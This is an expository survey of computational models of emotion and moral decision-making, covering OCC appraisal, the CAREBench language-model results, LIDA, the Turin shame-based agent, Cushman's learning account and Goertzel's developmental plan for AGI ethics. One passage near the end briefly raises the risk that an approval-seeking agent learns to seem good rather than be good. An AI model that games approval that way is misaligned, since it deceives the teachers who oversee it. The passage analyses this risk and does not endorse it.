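OCC resembles a decision tree. Many other appraisal theories rate a situation on several scales, called appraisal variables, so that each situation is a point in a space and each emotion corresponds to a region of that space. Smith describes several of these theories. Klaus Scherer's theory has four groups of checks: whether the event is relevant, what it implies for one's goals, whether one can cope with it, and how it compares with one's own standards and those of one's group. Ira Roseman's theory uses seven variables to distinguish 17 emotions. One variable, whether the problem lies in someone's character, separates contempt from anger.

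The extra variables matter if the colleague who took the credit can also have you dismissed. In Scherer's theory, your power to do anything about the situation is then very low, which moves the point from the region of anger towards fear. In OCC, the anger stays the same, and the program would have to consider a separate event, the possible dismissal, to derive fear. Fear and anger are also hard to distinguish on the two scales that researchers use most often, pleasantness and arousal, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

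A space can represent mixed and intermediate states that a list of 22 names leaves out. However, someone still has to choose the scales, and the theories differ on which to use. Smith reports little evidence linking individual appraisal variables to how people look or what they do. A designer who switches from the tree to the space must also supply more judgements.

### What a character must know about a banana

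Bartneck, Lyons and Saerbeck (2017) criticise those judgements in *The Relationship Between Emotion Models and Artificial Intelligence*. In their example, a user gives a bunch of bananas to a character that likes them. By their reading of OCC, the character should pity the user for having no bananas left, feel satisfied at getting them, admire the generous act and love the fruit.

The character can arrive at these four emotions only if it knows that it is on good terms with the user, that the user will miss the bananas, and that users have no obligation to hand out fruit, since otherwise the gift would not be admirable. It also needs a goal that bananas serve, such as staying alive. OCC supplies none of this, so the designer has to. Bartneck and his colleagues say that the character begins with less knowledge than a newborn baby and without even basic instincts.

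Aria works roughly by listing every possible event in a table with its emotions, but for somebody's home the list would be endless. Grouping bananas, bread and coconuts as food shortens it, though Bartneck and colleagues think this too works only in very limited worlds. The character also needs a memory, because the tenth banana in a row should please it less than the first. Bartneck (2002), in *Integrating the OCC Model of Emotions in Embodied Characters*, had already criticized OCC for lacking such a history.

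They also doubt that a character needs 22 emotions. If it shows them only on its face, all eleven positive ones appear as a smile. Ortony himself later proposed a much shorter list for such characters. This advice is sensible for robots with faces, but it does not apply to a program that has to explain who is to blame, because gratitude and gratification differ in who acted.

Minsky wrote that the question was whether machines could be intelligent without emotions. Bartneck and his colleagues ask in reply whether emotional machines will be intelligent. Their argument is sound, and it applies to every appraisal theory, because the rules cover only the last step, from an interpreted event to an emotion. An agent that mistakes an accident for a theft will get angry at the wrong time however good its rules are. But Bartneck and his colleagues assume the AI of their day. The newest work they cite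 dates from 2007, when the best hope for general knowledge was Cyc, a hand-built database of common sense that was still largely incomplete.

### Language models as a source of judgements

Language models learn from their training text what people tend to want, such as credit for their work, so nobody has to supply that knowledge separately. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early attempt to combine this knowledge with OCC. The researchers gave a language model a set of OCC-style rules and described situations that a woman called Anne might be in. The model had to judge how desirable and how certain each event was. Twelve situations are too few to conclude much from, but the model named the emotion correctly in 10 of them. It missed disappointment and fears-confirmed, which both depend on comparing what happened with what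 Anne had expected.

Yin, Liu and colleagues objected in their 2025 review, *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, that systems trained to recognise emotions often fail to infer what caused them. To examine the causes directly, Zhaoyue Sun, Gross and colleagues collected 1,000 true stories for *CAREBench* (May 2026) from people in Britain and the United States, each about a recent event that had stirred the writer's emotions. The writers answered five questions about the event: how much it mattered, whether things went as expected, how it helped or hurt them, whether they felt in control, and who was responsible. They then rated 22 more specific statements, such as "This situation is fair and deserved", and chose their emotions from ten positive and ten negative groups. For 500 of the stories, five strangers read the text and tried to answer as the writer would have.

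Six language models did the same. The table compares the F1 scores (out of 100) of the two strongest models with those of the strangers, counting the writers' own answers as correct.

| Task | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the 22 ratings (lower is better) | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Negative emotions, F1 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 63.0 |
| Positive emotions, F1 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 55.6 |
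| Explanations consistent with the writer's | 45% | 57% | 57% |
| Explanations picked as closest to the writer's | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The models matched or beat a human stranger on most of these measures. They did worse on positive emotions, where they tended to miss hope, gratitude and inspiration, and judges picked GPT-5.2's explanations as the closest less often than the strangers'. The gap in positive emotions depends partly on the scoring method. The figures above average the scores of individual stories, but pooling the labels from all the stories gives Claude 53.5 and the human observers 52.5.

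The models were best at judging whether an event mattered and worst at judging responsibility, control and certainty. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use their judgements as input to OCC, because responsibility separates anger from distress and certainty separates disappointment from distress. Sun and colleagues point out that children also learn to judge relevance before responsibility and control. This resemblance does not show that models develop as children do, and a stranger reading a short story may have little information about responsibility or control.

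Sun and her colleagues also tested whether the models infer emotions from appraisals or guess them from the wording. When they gave a model the writer's own account of what mattered and who was responsible, its ratings became more accurate. When the model relied on an account it had written itself, the results mostly got worse, possibly because the models tended to exaggerate the feelings in their accounts. GPT-5.2's score for negative emotions fell by about 10 points and Claude's by 5 or 6. Going through the appraisals in order, as OCC prescribes, was less reliable than naming the emotion directly. However, the experiment did not apply OCC's rules to the ratings, and the researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning.

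In another experiment, the researchers replaced the writer's account with that of a stranger who had judged the event differently. If a model relies on appraisals, its ratings should move towards the stranger's. The ratings from Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 did so on most questions. Those from EmoLLaMA, which other researchers had trained on emotional text, hardly moved, although its explanations had matched the writers' wording best. Two other models named negative emotions fairly well but their ratings moved only slightly, so a model can score well on labels without relying much on appraisals. Tests of this kind do not show whether a model also represents emotions internally, for example as emotion vectors.

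Newer models have since replaced both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the numbers probably understate what a designer could get now. Even so, these results greatly weaken the part of Bartneck's objection that concerns general knowledge, because designers no longer need to write a table of objects such as bananas.

His objection about standards is harder to answer. A language model that rates a situation as unfair has to apply some standard, even if the designer never chose one. With hand-written rules, the designer of the office example could at least look up the standard that produced the 0.8. Different people also hold different standards. Sun and her colleagues sampled repeated answers from the four smaller models to see whether the answers would disagree on the same questions as the five human observers did. The models did little better than chance, and describing each observer's age,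 background and personality to them barely helped.

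## Emotion in the moral decisions of artificial agents

The OCC rules determine how an agent feels about something that has already happened. Emotion can also play a part earlier, while the agent is choosing what to do. In the LIDA architecture, thoughts and actions compete, and feelings help some of them win. An agent designed at the University of Turin predicts how proud or ashamed each of its plans would make it, and compares the totals. The psychologist Fiery Cushman explains the influence of emotion through the values that people learn to attach to actions, rather than through a separate emotional system.

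### One cycle in LIDA

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed LIDA from a program that found new postings for US sailors. LIDA follows Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which the brain runs many specialised processes at once, these compete for attention, and the winner's content goes out to the rest. In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen described how the same mechanism could make many moral decisions without a special moral component.

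LIDA repeats a cycle of perceiving, attending and acting. A cycle takes about 300 milliseconds, and because cycles overlap, five to ten of them can occur in a second. Their main example concerns Photoshop, an expensive image editor. Suppose an office worker whose mind works like LIDA has learned to use it on the company's computer. One cycle might go as follows:

1. Simple detectors pick out features of the screen, and perceptual memory, a network of linked nodes, recognises the program. Some nodes stand for feelings, and the one for pleasure becomes active too.
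2. These nodes enter a workspace, where they call up memories, such as an evening spent sorting photographs at home. The memories bring feelings of their own. Small programs called codelets assemble everything into a model of the current situation.
3. Other codelets each put forward part of this model for attention. Feelings add strength to any part that contains them, so "copy Photoshop to the computer at home" beats an unanswered email.
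4. LIDA broadcasts the winning part to the whole system. Wallach and colleagues treat the broadcast as the content of consciousness, at least in function.
5. The broadcast activates templates in procedural memory, each of which links a context to an action and its likely result. A feeling strengthens any template whose context includes it. LIDA then selects one action and carries it out.

Feelings add weight first to what the agent attends to and then to what it does. Each feeling node is permanently either positive or negative, and its activation represents the feeling's current strength. Feelings also affect how the agent carries out an action, as when an angry person squeezes a can of soda harder. Stronger feelings increase how much the agent learns up to a point, after which learning declines.

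An agent's values begin as links between feelings and particular people, objects or acts. Wallach and colleagues point out that some of these links will be bad, such as a negative feeling toward anyone outside the agent's own group. They rely on explicit rules and deliberation to correct the bad links.

### The argument over Photoshop

In a familiar situation, the agent acts at the end of a single cycle. In a new one, the action it selects is to start deliberating. LIDA's method of deliberating comes from William James, who thought that an idea leads to action once nothing in the mind objects to it. Some attention codelets act as proposers, some as objectors and some as supporters, and Franklin's group added a timekeeper.

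When the idea of copying Photoshop comes to mind, the timekeeper starts a timer. The agent associates copying with stealing, so the proposal calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory, and an objector brings the rule to attention. The objection stops and resets the timer. A supporter then brings up the point that most of the work at home would be for the company, and the timer starts again. If the timer runs out before another objection arises, the agent will almost certainly copy the program.

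The argument eventually ends because each codelet loses some strength whenever it gets attention and the timer gets a little shorter at each restart. A strong rule can outlast a weak wish and force the agent to find a better proposal, such as buying its own licence. But the soundness of an objection has no direct effect on the outcome, so a strong enough wish can outlast a sound objection that is weakly activated. The shrinking timer also favours action, because the agent acts when time runs out and each restart leaves less time for objections. Wallach and colleagues accept that LIDA is morally neutral in itself and could act on a strong impulse without considering anyone else.

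The agent can turn the result of deliberation into a habit. If it applies the rule often enough, it may form a node for "don't copy software without a licence" that is linked to negative feelings. The node then stops the proposal from arising. After each action, another codelet draws attention to any difference between the expected and actual results, which makes the action more or less likely in future. This is a risky way to learn morals, because a theft that went exactly as planned would give the agent no reason to change.

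By 2010 the program for sailors and parts of LIDA were running. Franklin's group had implemented James's proposers, objectors and supporters as codelets, but not a supervising process to cut short an argument that had gone on too long. Nobody had yet designed codelets to detect morally relevant information, such as distress in someone's face. LIDA also could not represent what other people believe or intend, which it would need to do to work out that the software company had not agreed to the copy. Wallach and colleagues describe how the argument about copying Photoshop would go, but report no test of a LIDA agent on a moral dilemma. They also leave open whether a number that represents a feeling could do everything the feeling does in a person.

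### Choosing by anticipated shame

LIDA's feelings push an agent towards an option without giving it a reason. *Emotional Range in Value-sensitive Deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013) describes an agent that can state its reasons, because its designer writes its values down. Each value has a list of conditions that violate it and two numbers between −1 and 1, one for its importance to the agent and one for the degree to which society shares it. When one of the conditions comes true, the agent adopts the moral goal of restoring the value, and this goal competes with its personal ones.

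The agent considers several plans for each goal and estimates each plan's chance of success and its cost in effort. It then predicts four of OCC's emotions:

joy = chance × importance of the personal goals achieved ÷ cost

distress = chance × importance of the personal goals made impossible ÷ cost

pride = chance × (importance + social support) of the values restored ÷ cost

self-reproach = chance × (importance + social support) of the values violated ÷ cost

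score = (joy + pride) − (distress + self-reproach)

The agent carries out the plan with the highest score. In the main example, Max wants Mary's chocolate candy and can steal it or ask for it. Suppose the candy has an importance of 0.8 to him, while honesty has 0.6 and social support 0.5, which together make 1.1. The table adds Heinz, who has the same attitude to honesty. His wife's survival is a personal goal worth 0.9, and her illness also puts at stake the value of protecting life, worth 1.8. The numbers are invented, every cost is 1, and no plan causes distress.

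| Plan | Chance | Joy | Pride | Self-reproach | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max steals the candy | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.99 | −0.27 |
| Max asks Mary for it | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Heinz steals the drug | 0.7 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.77 | 1.12 |
| Heinz asks the druggist again | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.27 |

Max asks, although asking is less likely to work than stealing. He would steal if he valued honesty at less than about 0.44. Heinz steals and expects to feel both proud and ashamed, which seems to fit the case.

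However, an agent without emotions would make the same choices if it subtracted the violated values directly. All four formulas contain the same chance and the same cost, so the score is the plan's gains minus its damage, multiplied by the chance and divided by the cost. The emotions are more useful after the action, when the agent compares the actual result with its goals and values and can express remorse, gratitude or anger. Such expression matters a good deal for the virtual companions and story characters that Battaglino and colleagues wanted to build.

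The formulas also have some odd consequences. A thief who is unlikely to succeed expects to feel little self-reproach, even though trying to steal is already dishonest. If Max's only two plans were thefts with the same chance of success, he would choose the more laborious one, because dividing a negative score by a higher cost brings it closer to zero. If stealing were his only plan, the published procedure would select it even with a negative score, because it picks the best plan available and has no option of doing nothing. Battaglino and colleagues clearly intended something else, because they say Max will drop the goal if honesty matters more to him than chocolate. A designer could fix this by adding inaction as a plan with a score of zero.

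Social support causes a deeper problem. An agent convinced that a local custom is cruel might give the relevant value an importance of 0.9, but live in a society that firmly rejects that value, giving it a support of −0.9. The sum is zero, so the agent would expect no shame from joining in. The model also treats an action as deserving praise only if the agent did it to restore a value, but as deserving blame if it violates a value, whatever the motive. The boy in Piaget's story who broke fifteen cups without meaning any harm would therefore be to blame, as younger children tend to think. As of 2013, Battaglino and colleagues had not yet implemented the model or checked its equations against human behaviour.

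### Learning not to push

In 2013 Cushman proposed that the two processes behind moral judgement differ in whether they assign value to actions or to outcomes. He was responding to Greene's theory, in which an emotional response makes people refuse to push a man off a footbridge and deliberate thought favours saving five lives. Cushman thought Greene was wrong to divide the processes into emotional and rational ones. The thought that five deaths are worse than one moves people to act only if they care about the deaths, so the supposedly rational process involves feeling. The supposedly emotional process must also process information, because it has to tell a push from the pull of a switch.

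Computer scientists had already described both as ways for an agent to learn from reward. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation, and adjusts it after every attempt. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + value of the best next action − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. Counting the next action's value as if it were a reward lets credit spread backwards from a distant goal to the early steps that lead there. The learner stores a value for each action in each situation, but keeps no record of what the action leads to.

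A model-based learner builds a map of causes and effects. It can update the map with a similar rule, and then use the map to work out what an action is worth:

new probability of an outcome = old probability + learning rate × (1 if it happened or 0 if it did not − old probability)

value of an action = sum, over its possible outcomes, of (probability × value of the outcome)

This is closer to what people usually call reasoning. It can respond immediately to new information, but the number of possible futures grows quickly with the number of steps.

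Suppose a child pushes other children three times. Each time the victim cries and an adult scolds, for a total reward of −10, and nothing further follows. With a learning rate of 0.3, the value of pushing someone goes from 0 to −3, then −5.1, then about −6.6. The same child flips plenty of light switches and nothing bad happens. Years later, the two systems assess the trolley cases like this:

| Action | Stored value of the action | Predicted deaths if you act | Predicted deaths if you don't |
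|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the footbridge | −6.6 | 1 | 5 |
| Pull the switch | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The model-based system assigns a higher value to acting than to not acting in both cases. The model-free system assigns a negative value only to the push, which is why the footbridge is a dilemma and the switch is fairly easy. Cushman gives no formula for settling the conflict, so the theory explains why people hesitate on the footbridge better than it predicts how many will push.

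The same idea applies to other patterns in moral judgement. A plan that uses the man's body to stop the trolley includes the step "harm a person", which has usually turned out badly in the past, while a plan to divert the trolley doesn't include that step, even if the trolley then hits someone. People also think it is worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote, and Cushman suggests that a system that attaches values to actions has little to attach them to when someone does nothing.

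Some of Cushman's evidence comes from rats that learn to press a lever for food when hungry. Under some conditions, they keep pressing even after they have been fed until they want no more, as if the action had become valuable in itself. People show something similar with harm. In a 2012 experiment, Cushman and his colleagues asked volunteers to perform actions such as hitting a false leg with a hammer or firing a fake gun at the experimenter. The volunteers' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same or made similar harmless movements. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so the prospect of harm does not explain the reaction. In other studies, people who disliked the idea of stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save several, even when the questionnaires were two years apart.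 Distress at seeing someone injured predicted those judgements weakly or not at all.

Hardly any of the volunteers can have learned from experience not to shoot people. Cushman answers that people can also learn an action's value from films and from what others tell them, and some brain imaging evidence supports this. But this makes the theory harder to refute, since almost any aversion could have come from something a person once saw. A better test is his prediction that an unusual way of harming someone will seem less wrong than a usual one. For example, pushing a man off the bridge with one's buttocks should seem less bad than pushing him equally hard with one's hands. In 2013 he left this test for future research. He also excluded some aversions from the theory, notably the aversion to sibling incest, which seems partly inborn.

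On Cushman's account, any model-free learner acquires likes and dislikes for actions, so an engineer would not need to add an emotion module but would have to pay attention to the learner's history. A warehouse robot that had earned rewards for pushing boxes, and had never pushed a person, would not be reluctant to push someone off the footbridge. The Turin agent has no equivalent of this reluctance, since it works out the effects of every plan and scores them. LIDA comes closer, because it can attach a bad feeling to an action through repetition and then avoid the action without deliberating.

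### Whether the feeling comes first

All three designs involve assumptions about how feeling and judgement are related in people. *Emotion and moral judgment* (Avramova and Inbar, 2013) distinguishes three claims of increasing strength: that emotions follow from moral judgements, that they amplify judgements people would make anyway, and that they can lead people to judge a morally neutral act as wrong.

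Hardly anyone disputes that wrongdoing provokes emotion. Witnessing cruelty makes people angry, and unfair treatment in an economic game activates some of the same facial muscles as a foul taste. It is harder to find out whether people have to judge an act wrong before they feel the emotion. Bucciarelli, Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2008), in *The psychology of moral reasoning*, asked 47 students in Turin to read 40 one-sentence stories and say whether their emotional or moral reaction came first. At least 30 students agreed that emotion came first for 19 stories and that the moral evaluation came first for eight, with no such consensus on the other 13. For a story about lying to get an innocent person imprisoned, 41 students said the evaluation came first. In a second experiment, other students were quicker to say how a story made them feel if it was one of the 19 emotion-first stories, and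 quicker to say whether it was right or wrong if it was one of the eight evaluation-first stories.

Bucciarelli and colleagues conclude that emotion and moral evaluation are separate systems that run in parallel. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because people are poor at observing the order of their own mental events, and the response times include reading the story, so they may only show which question was easier to answer. The story with the clearest evidence that emotion came first, about two friends who always celebrate each other's birthdays, barely involves morality. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that one reaction always produces the other.

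They also asked ten people to think aloud while deciding which of two people was more to blame or deserved more praise. In one story, a dealer sells a gun without any checks and the buyer shoots his wife. In 35 per cent of the answers, people reasoned their way to a verdict, and in 15 per cent they gave one immediately. In the other half, they gave a verdict followed straight away by "because", so they could have reasoned either before or after reaching it. The stories were designed to require some thought, so the percentages would probably be different for simpler ones, but the answers show that ordinary people sometimes reason before they judge.

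If emotion always came after judgement, a designer could calculate the verdict first and add the feelings afterwards for display. The Turin agent would need almost no changes, since its choices do not depend on the emotions in its formulas. LIDA would be a poor model of people, because its feelings affect which objections it considers. Cushman's theory could still hold, because a stored value can influence a verdict whether or not the person feels anything at the time.

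### Disgust, anger and harsher verdicts

Most experiments on the second claim have used disgust. Researchers expose people to a bad smell, a dirty room or an unpleasant film, then ask them to judge unrelated offences. Early studies found that disgust made verdicts harsher. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015) combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, which is very small. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate was −0.01. The review argues against strong claims that feelings cause moral judgements. A later paper, *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral*, says it is still unclear whether the effect can be replicated.

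Disgust may not cause the effects that do appear. Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox (2016), in *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments*, had people judge offences with one hand in imitation vomit, ice water or water at room temperature. Those with a hand in ice water judged most severely, so discomfort alone may be enough to make judgements harsher. In a second study, people with a hand in the vomit recommended harsher punishment for violations of purity than for other offences, and ice water had the opposite effect. Disgust may therefore still have a narrower influence, on judgements about purity.

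People who are easily disgusted tend to make stricter moral judgements. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, so sensitivity to disgust accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in judgement. We cannot tell from this correlation whether one causes the other, and a strict upbringing could produce both.

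Anger may be a better candidate than disgust. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, 400 people each read one of 40 stories and rated their emotions and how good or bad the act was. Anger was strongly related to the moral ratings, but disgust was not. An experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, which Avramova and Inbar describe, comes closer to showing that anger affects moral judgement. People watched a video of a man beating up a teenager and then judged unrelated cases of negligence. Their anger made them more punitive if they believed the attacker had escaped punishment, but not if they knew he had been punished.

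The disgust studies do not test the feelings that matter most to the three designs. A smell in the laboratory has nothing to do with the offence, whereas anger at a theft is about the theft. The studies' failure is therefore evidence that irrelevant feelings do not influence moral judgement, but it leaves open whether relevant ones do. In LIDA, an irrelevant feeling could strengthen a moral objection if the two happened to enter the competition for attention together. People seem to keep such feelings out of their moral judgements rather well, so a designer who wanted to imitate people should prevent this. The Turin agent already does, because each of its emotions comes from the effect of a plan on a goal or a value.

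Studies of brain damage are meant to show how people judge without the relevant feelings, rather than with irrelevant ones added. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion, are more willing than other people to push the man off the footbridge. Avramova and Inbar are cautious about this result because the region also helps people plan, compare outcomes and take another person's point of view. The patients also give normal answers to many other moral questions, so whatever they have lost is not necessary for moral judgement in general. Cushman's account can explain both findings if the damage weakens the stored values of actions but leaves the prediction of outcomes intact, though the studies do not rule out other explanations.

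### Whether feeling can make an act wrong

The best evidence for the third claim is a 2005 experiment in which Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. The participants then read several stories, including one about a student representative who chose topics that would make for a good discussion. They judged his conduct more harshly when the story contained the word, though he had done nothing wrong. Avramova and Inbar consider the support for this claim very limited. Some everyday judgements also count against its strongest form, since many people think tax evasion is wrong without feeling much about it.

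The Turin agent could not reproduce the hypnosis result, because its designer lists its values before it has any emotions. LIDA might reproduce it if the disgust became attached to the thought of the student and strengthened an objector. Cushman's theory covers related cases, such as the reluctance to fire a fake gun, but it attributes that aversion to a long history of learning, and a single moment of disgust would hardly change a stored value.

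If the third claim were true of moral judgement in general, a machine would need emotions, or something that served the same function, to tell right from wrong in the way people do. The question Wallach and colleagues left open, whether a number can stand in for a feeling, would then be urgent. If emotion and evaluation run in parallel, as Bucciarelli and colleagues propose, LIDA should still reach many of its verdicts with the feeling nodes switched off. Someone with a working version could test this by running the Photoshop case with those nodes on and then off, to see whether the rule against stealing still prevents the copying.

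## Moral stages as a plan for educating a machine

The Turin agent's designer writes down its values before it does anything. Ben Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj, two AI researchers, wanted a machine to learn its values from human teachers instead, in roughly the order in which Piaget and Kohlberg thought children do. They presented the plan in 2008 at a workshop of AGI-08, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as a person can.

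### Four stages of thinking

The plan starts from how a machine reasons. Goertzel's systems, first Novamente and later OpenCog, attach a probability to each thing they believe and combine beliefs step by step. In simplified form, one such step works like this:

chance of C given A = (chance of B given A × chance of C given B) + (chance of not-B given A × chance of C given not-B)

Suppose a game character is about to pull a ball out of another character's hands. Using invented numbers, it estimates a 0.9 chance that this counts as taking something that someone is using. It also estimates that people get upset with probability 0.8 when something they are using is taken, and 0.1 otherwise. The chance that the other character will be upset is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.73.

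A program can easily carry out a single inference step, but choosing which of many possible steps to take next is much harder. Goertzel and Bugaj's *Stages of Cognitive Development* calls this choice inference control and describes it as the main way people reasoned better than programs at the time. The four stages differ in how the system makes this choice.

| Stage | How the system chooses its next step | A typical task |
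|---|---|---|
| Infantile | By simple rules that programmers supplied | Finding out what cat hair tastes like |
| Concrete | By what worked in similar cases before | Seeing that water poured into a taller glass is still the same amount |
| Formal | By abstract learning about reasoning itself | Testing possible causes one at a time |
| Reflexive | By revising its own methods and structure | Rewriting part of its own program |

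Piaget's sequence ends with formal thinking, and Goertzel and Bugaj added the reflexive stage after it. They define the stages by mechanism, so a programmer could inspect a system to see which stage it had reached, which nobody can do with a child. But the definitions do not show that a machine has to go through them in this order. Goertzel and Bugaj acknowledged that cognitive science had essentially no developmental psychology abstract enough to apply to AIs.

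### Justice and empathy

*The Engineering and Development of Ethics* (Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, 2014), a chapter that Bugaj co-wrote, matches these stages to Kohlberg's. At the infantile stage, a system has no idea of other minds, so it can only be a blind egoist. Concrete thinking lets it learn what a group expects of its members, as at Kohlberg's conventional level, and formal thinking lets it work from principles. Better thinking makes better morals possible but doesn't guarantee them, because a system could reason formally and still keep its old beliefs.

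Goertzel and colleagues also think probabilistic reasoning is well suited to ethics, because it need not lead to the same action for everyone. Treating people as moral equals can mean treating them differently. A druggist who reasoned this way might charge a rich customer the full price and let Heinz pay in instalments.

Kohlberg's stages describe reasoning about justice. Goertzel and Bugaj took their account of empathy from Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg and whose book *In a Different Voice* (1982) describes a morality of care. In her account, people first look after themselves. They then become so absorbed in other people's feelings that they neglect their own needs, a stage with no equivalent in Kohlberg's scheme. Finally, they learn to care for both themselves and others.

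In OpenCog, empathy would be a kind of simulation. When the system perceived signs of another agent's emotion, it would call up a representation of that emotion and move it to the centre of attention. Goertzel and colleagues treat Gilligan's stages as increasing control over this simulation. They also suggest that a machine could learn fairness from experience, without a built-in sense of it.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out the combined scheme, which has four ethical stages.

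| Ethical stage | Thinking it needs | Moral outlook | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ethical | Infantile to early concrete | No consistent regard for others' rights, intentions or feelings | Present but erratic |
| Conventional | Concrete | Grasps the Golden Rule, fairness, and law and order | Steadier, especially towards those like itself |
| Mature | Formal | Works its principles into a coherent system | Reason extends it to unfamiliar people and decides when to follow it |
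| Enlightened | Reflexive | Judges case by case and will revise its deepest beliefs | Covers all sentient beings |

The last row is more an ideal than a prediction. Its full description includes recognising that one cannot operate at this level all the time, and Kohlberg had already failed to find people who reasoned consistently at his own top stage.

By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt thought that justice and care together were too narrow. In their view, a mature system should also have good habits, notice when a situation raises a moral question, and keep its own goals in order. They linked each of these to a different type of memory.

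### Lessons and teachers

The teaching has to fit the stage. A pre-ethical system would practise sharing in a virtual world, while a teacher expressed approval or disapproval and explained why. OpenCog's goals would at first incline it to seek that approval. A lecture on the nature of justice would not help yet, because the system would have nothing to connect it to. Once it knew some everyday justice, it could learn from cases in which justice and empathy conflict. It would learn abstract principles last, after it had used abstractions in other parts of life. It is much less clear what lesson would take a system from mature to enlightened ethics.

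Goertzel and colleagues also require the machine to see its teachers follow their own principles in many different situations. Bugaj and Goertzel justify this in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction* by arguing that an early AGI would probably learn a great deal by imitation, and would imitate hypocrisy as readily as kindness.

Bugaj and Goertzel therefore propose five rules for both humans and machines. An agent should act in ways it would want others to imitate, on principles that others can understand and that it would accept as universal laws. It should not expect anyone to follow a principle without having seen many examples of it, and its principles should fit together. They concede that nobody can satisfy all five rules at once. A parent who acted only on principles a two-year-old could understand would be a bad parent, so the rules have to be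 balanced against each other in each case.

The wish for approval is the riskiest part of the plan. As Byrnes later argued about his own approval reward, an agent can win approval by seeming good, which is easier than being good. The teacher's explanations might help, but a system could also learn merely to repeat them.

### How much of it existed

In *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1*, the book that contains both chapters, Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller report that OpenCog implemented only part of their design in late 2013. They intended human players to act as teachers in a virtual world, where OpenCog could control characters. The characters' motives came from Dörner's theory and included needs for energy, certainty and company. Goertzel and Pitt write that they had not chosen these needs to make the characters friendly, and were mainly studying how the needs interacted.

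The moral stages and the lessons remained a plan, and Bugaj and Goertzel themselves pointed out that nobody had a working AGI to teach. The plan could still be right, but no results support it, even from a simple character that learned to share before it learned what fairness is.

### Grading machines by Kohlberg's levels

In 2023, Shailendra Kumar and Sanghamitra Choudhury proposed a simpler use of Kohlberg's stages, which was to classify AI systems by their level of moral development. They suggested that people could help a machine become a more responsible moral agent by giving it suitable inputs. Their paper is exploratory and does not measure any machine's level.

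The classification is difficult to apply to many machines because Kohlberg assigned stages to reasons, which these machines do not have. A self-driving car that stops at a red light behaves like a driver who fears a fine, but also like one who believes in the rule of law. If its program contains only an instruction to stop, the car has neither reason, so it cannot be assigned a stage.

Hyeongjoo Kim and Sunyong Byun, two researchers in South Korea, used Kohlberg's theory to set the pass mark for a moral Turing test. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine passes for intelligent if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's, and a moral Turing test applies this idea to moral questions. Kim and Byun derived several types of moral action from the theory and gave their test to 422 Korean schoolchildren aged about ten. The children's answers fell between the first and second types,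 the lowest two. A future healthcare robot would pass if it responded similarly.

The study provides a human benchmark, but no robot took the test. A ten-year-old's level is a modest and sensible target for a first attempt, since researchers can find out how children respond. But few hospitals would put a ten-year-old in charge of a patient's medicine, and a robot that matched children's answers would not necessarily have the safeguards that make children fairly safe, such as adults nearby and very little power.

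### Is Kohlberg's scale sound?

All of these proposals depend on Kohlberg, whose critics have questioned both what his scale leaves out and what it measures.

In Gilligan's best-known example, two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, discussed the Heinz dilemma. Jake compared it to a maths problem and answered that a life is worth more than money. Amy worried that Heinz might go to prison and leave his wife without help, and wanted him to borrow the money or persuade the druggist to help. Gilligan objected that Kohlberg's scoring placed Amy a full stage lower than Jake, although she had noticed things he missed.

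Kohlberg's defenders replied that women do not generally score lower. In 1984 Lawrence Walker reviewed the studies and found few differences between the sexes, some of which probably reflected differences in education and work. EBSCO's *Gender and Morality* describes the later findings as varied. The reply answers the charge that the scale is unfair to women, but the scale could still underrate answers like Amy's from either sex. Kohlberg came to accept that care was part of morality and that his dilemmas did not measure it well. Goertzel and Bugaj's scheme is better supported on this point than one based on Kohlberg alone.

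Other critics think the top of the scale describes how educated Western liberals reason. In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries. People in most places seemed to move through the lower stages in Kohlberg's order, which supports his defenders. But post-conventional reasoning appeared mainly in cities and among the middle class, and was missing from the village societies. Snarey thought the scoring manual might overlook more communal kinds of principled reasoning. This matters more for a machine's teachers than for a psychologist, because they would be using the top of the scale as the goal of the machine's education.

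People also often reason at more than one stage. McGill University's website on the brain describes a study in which 85 per cent of the participants used at least three of Kohlberg's stages in their moral decisions, and a quarter moved among five. Kohlberg had allowed for some mixing, but requiring a machine to leave stage 2 behind before it starts on stage 3 would hold it to a standard that most adults don't meet.

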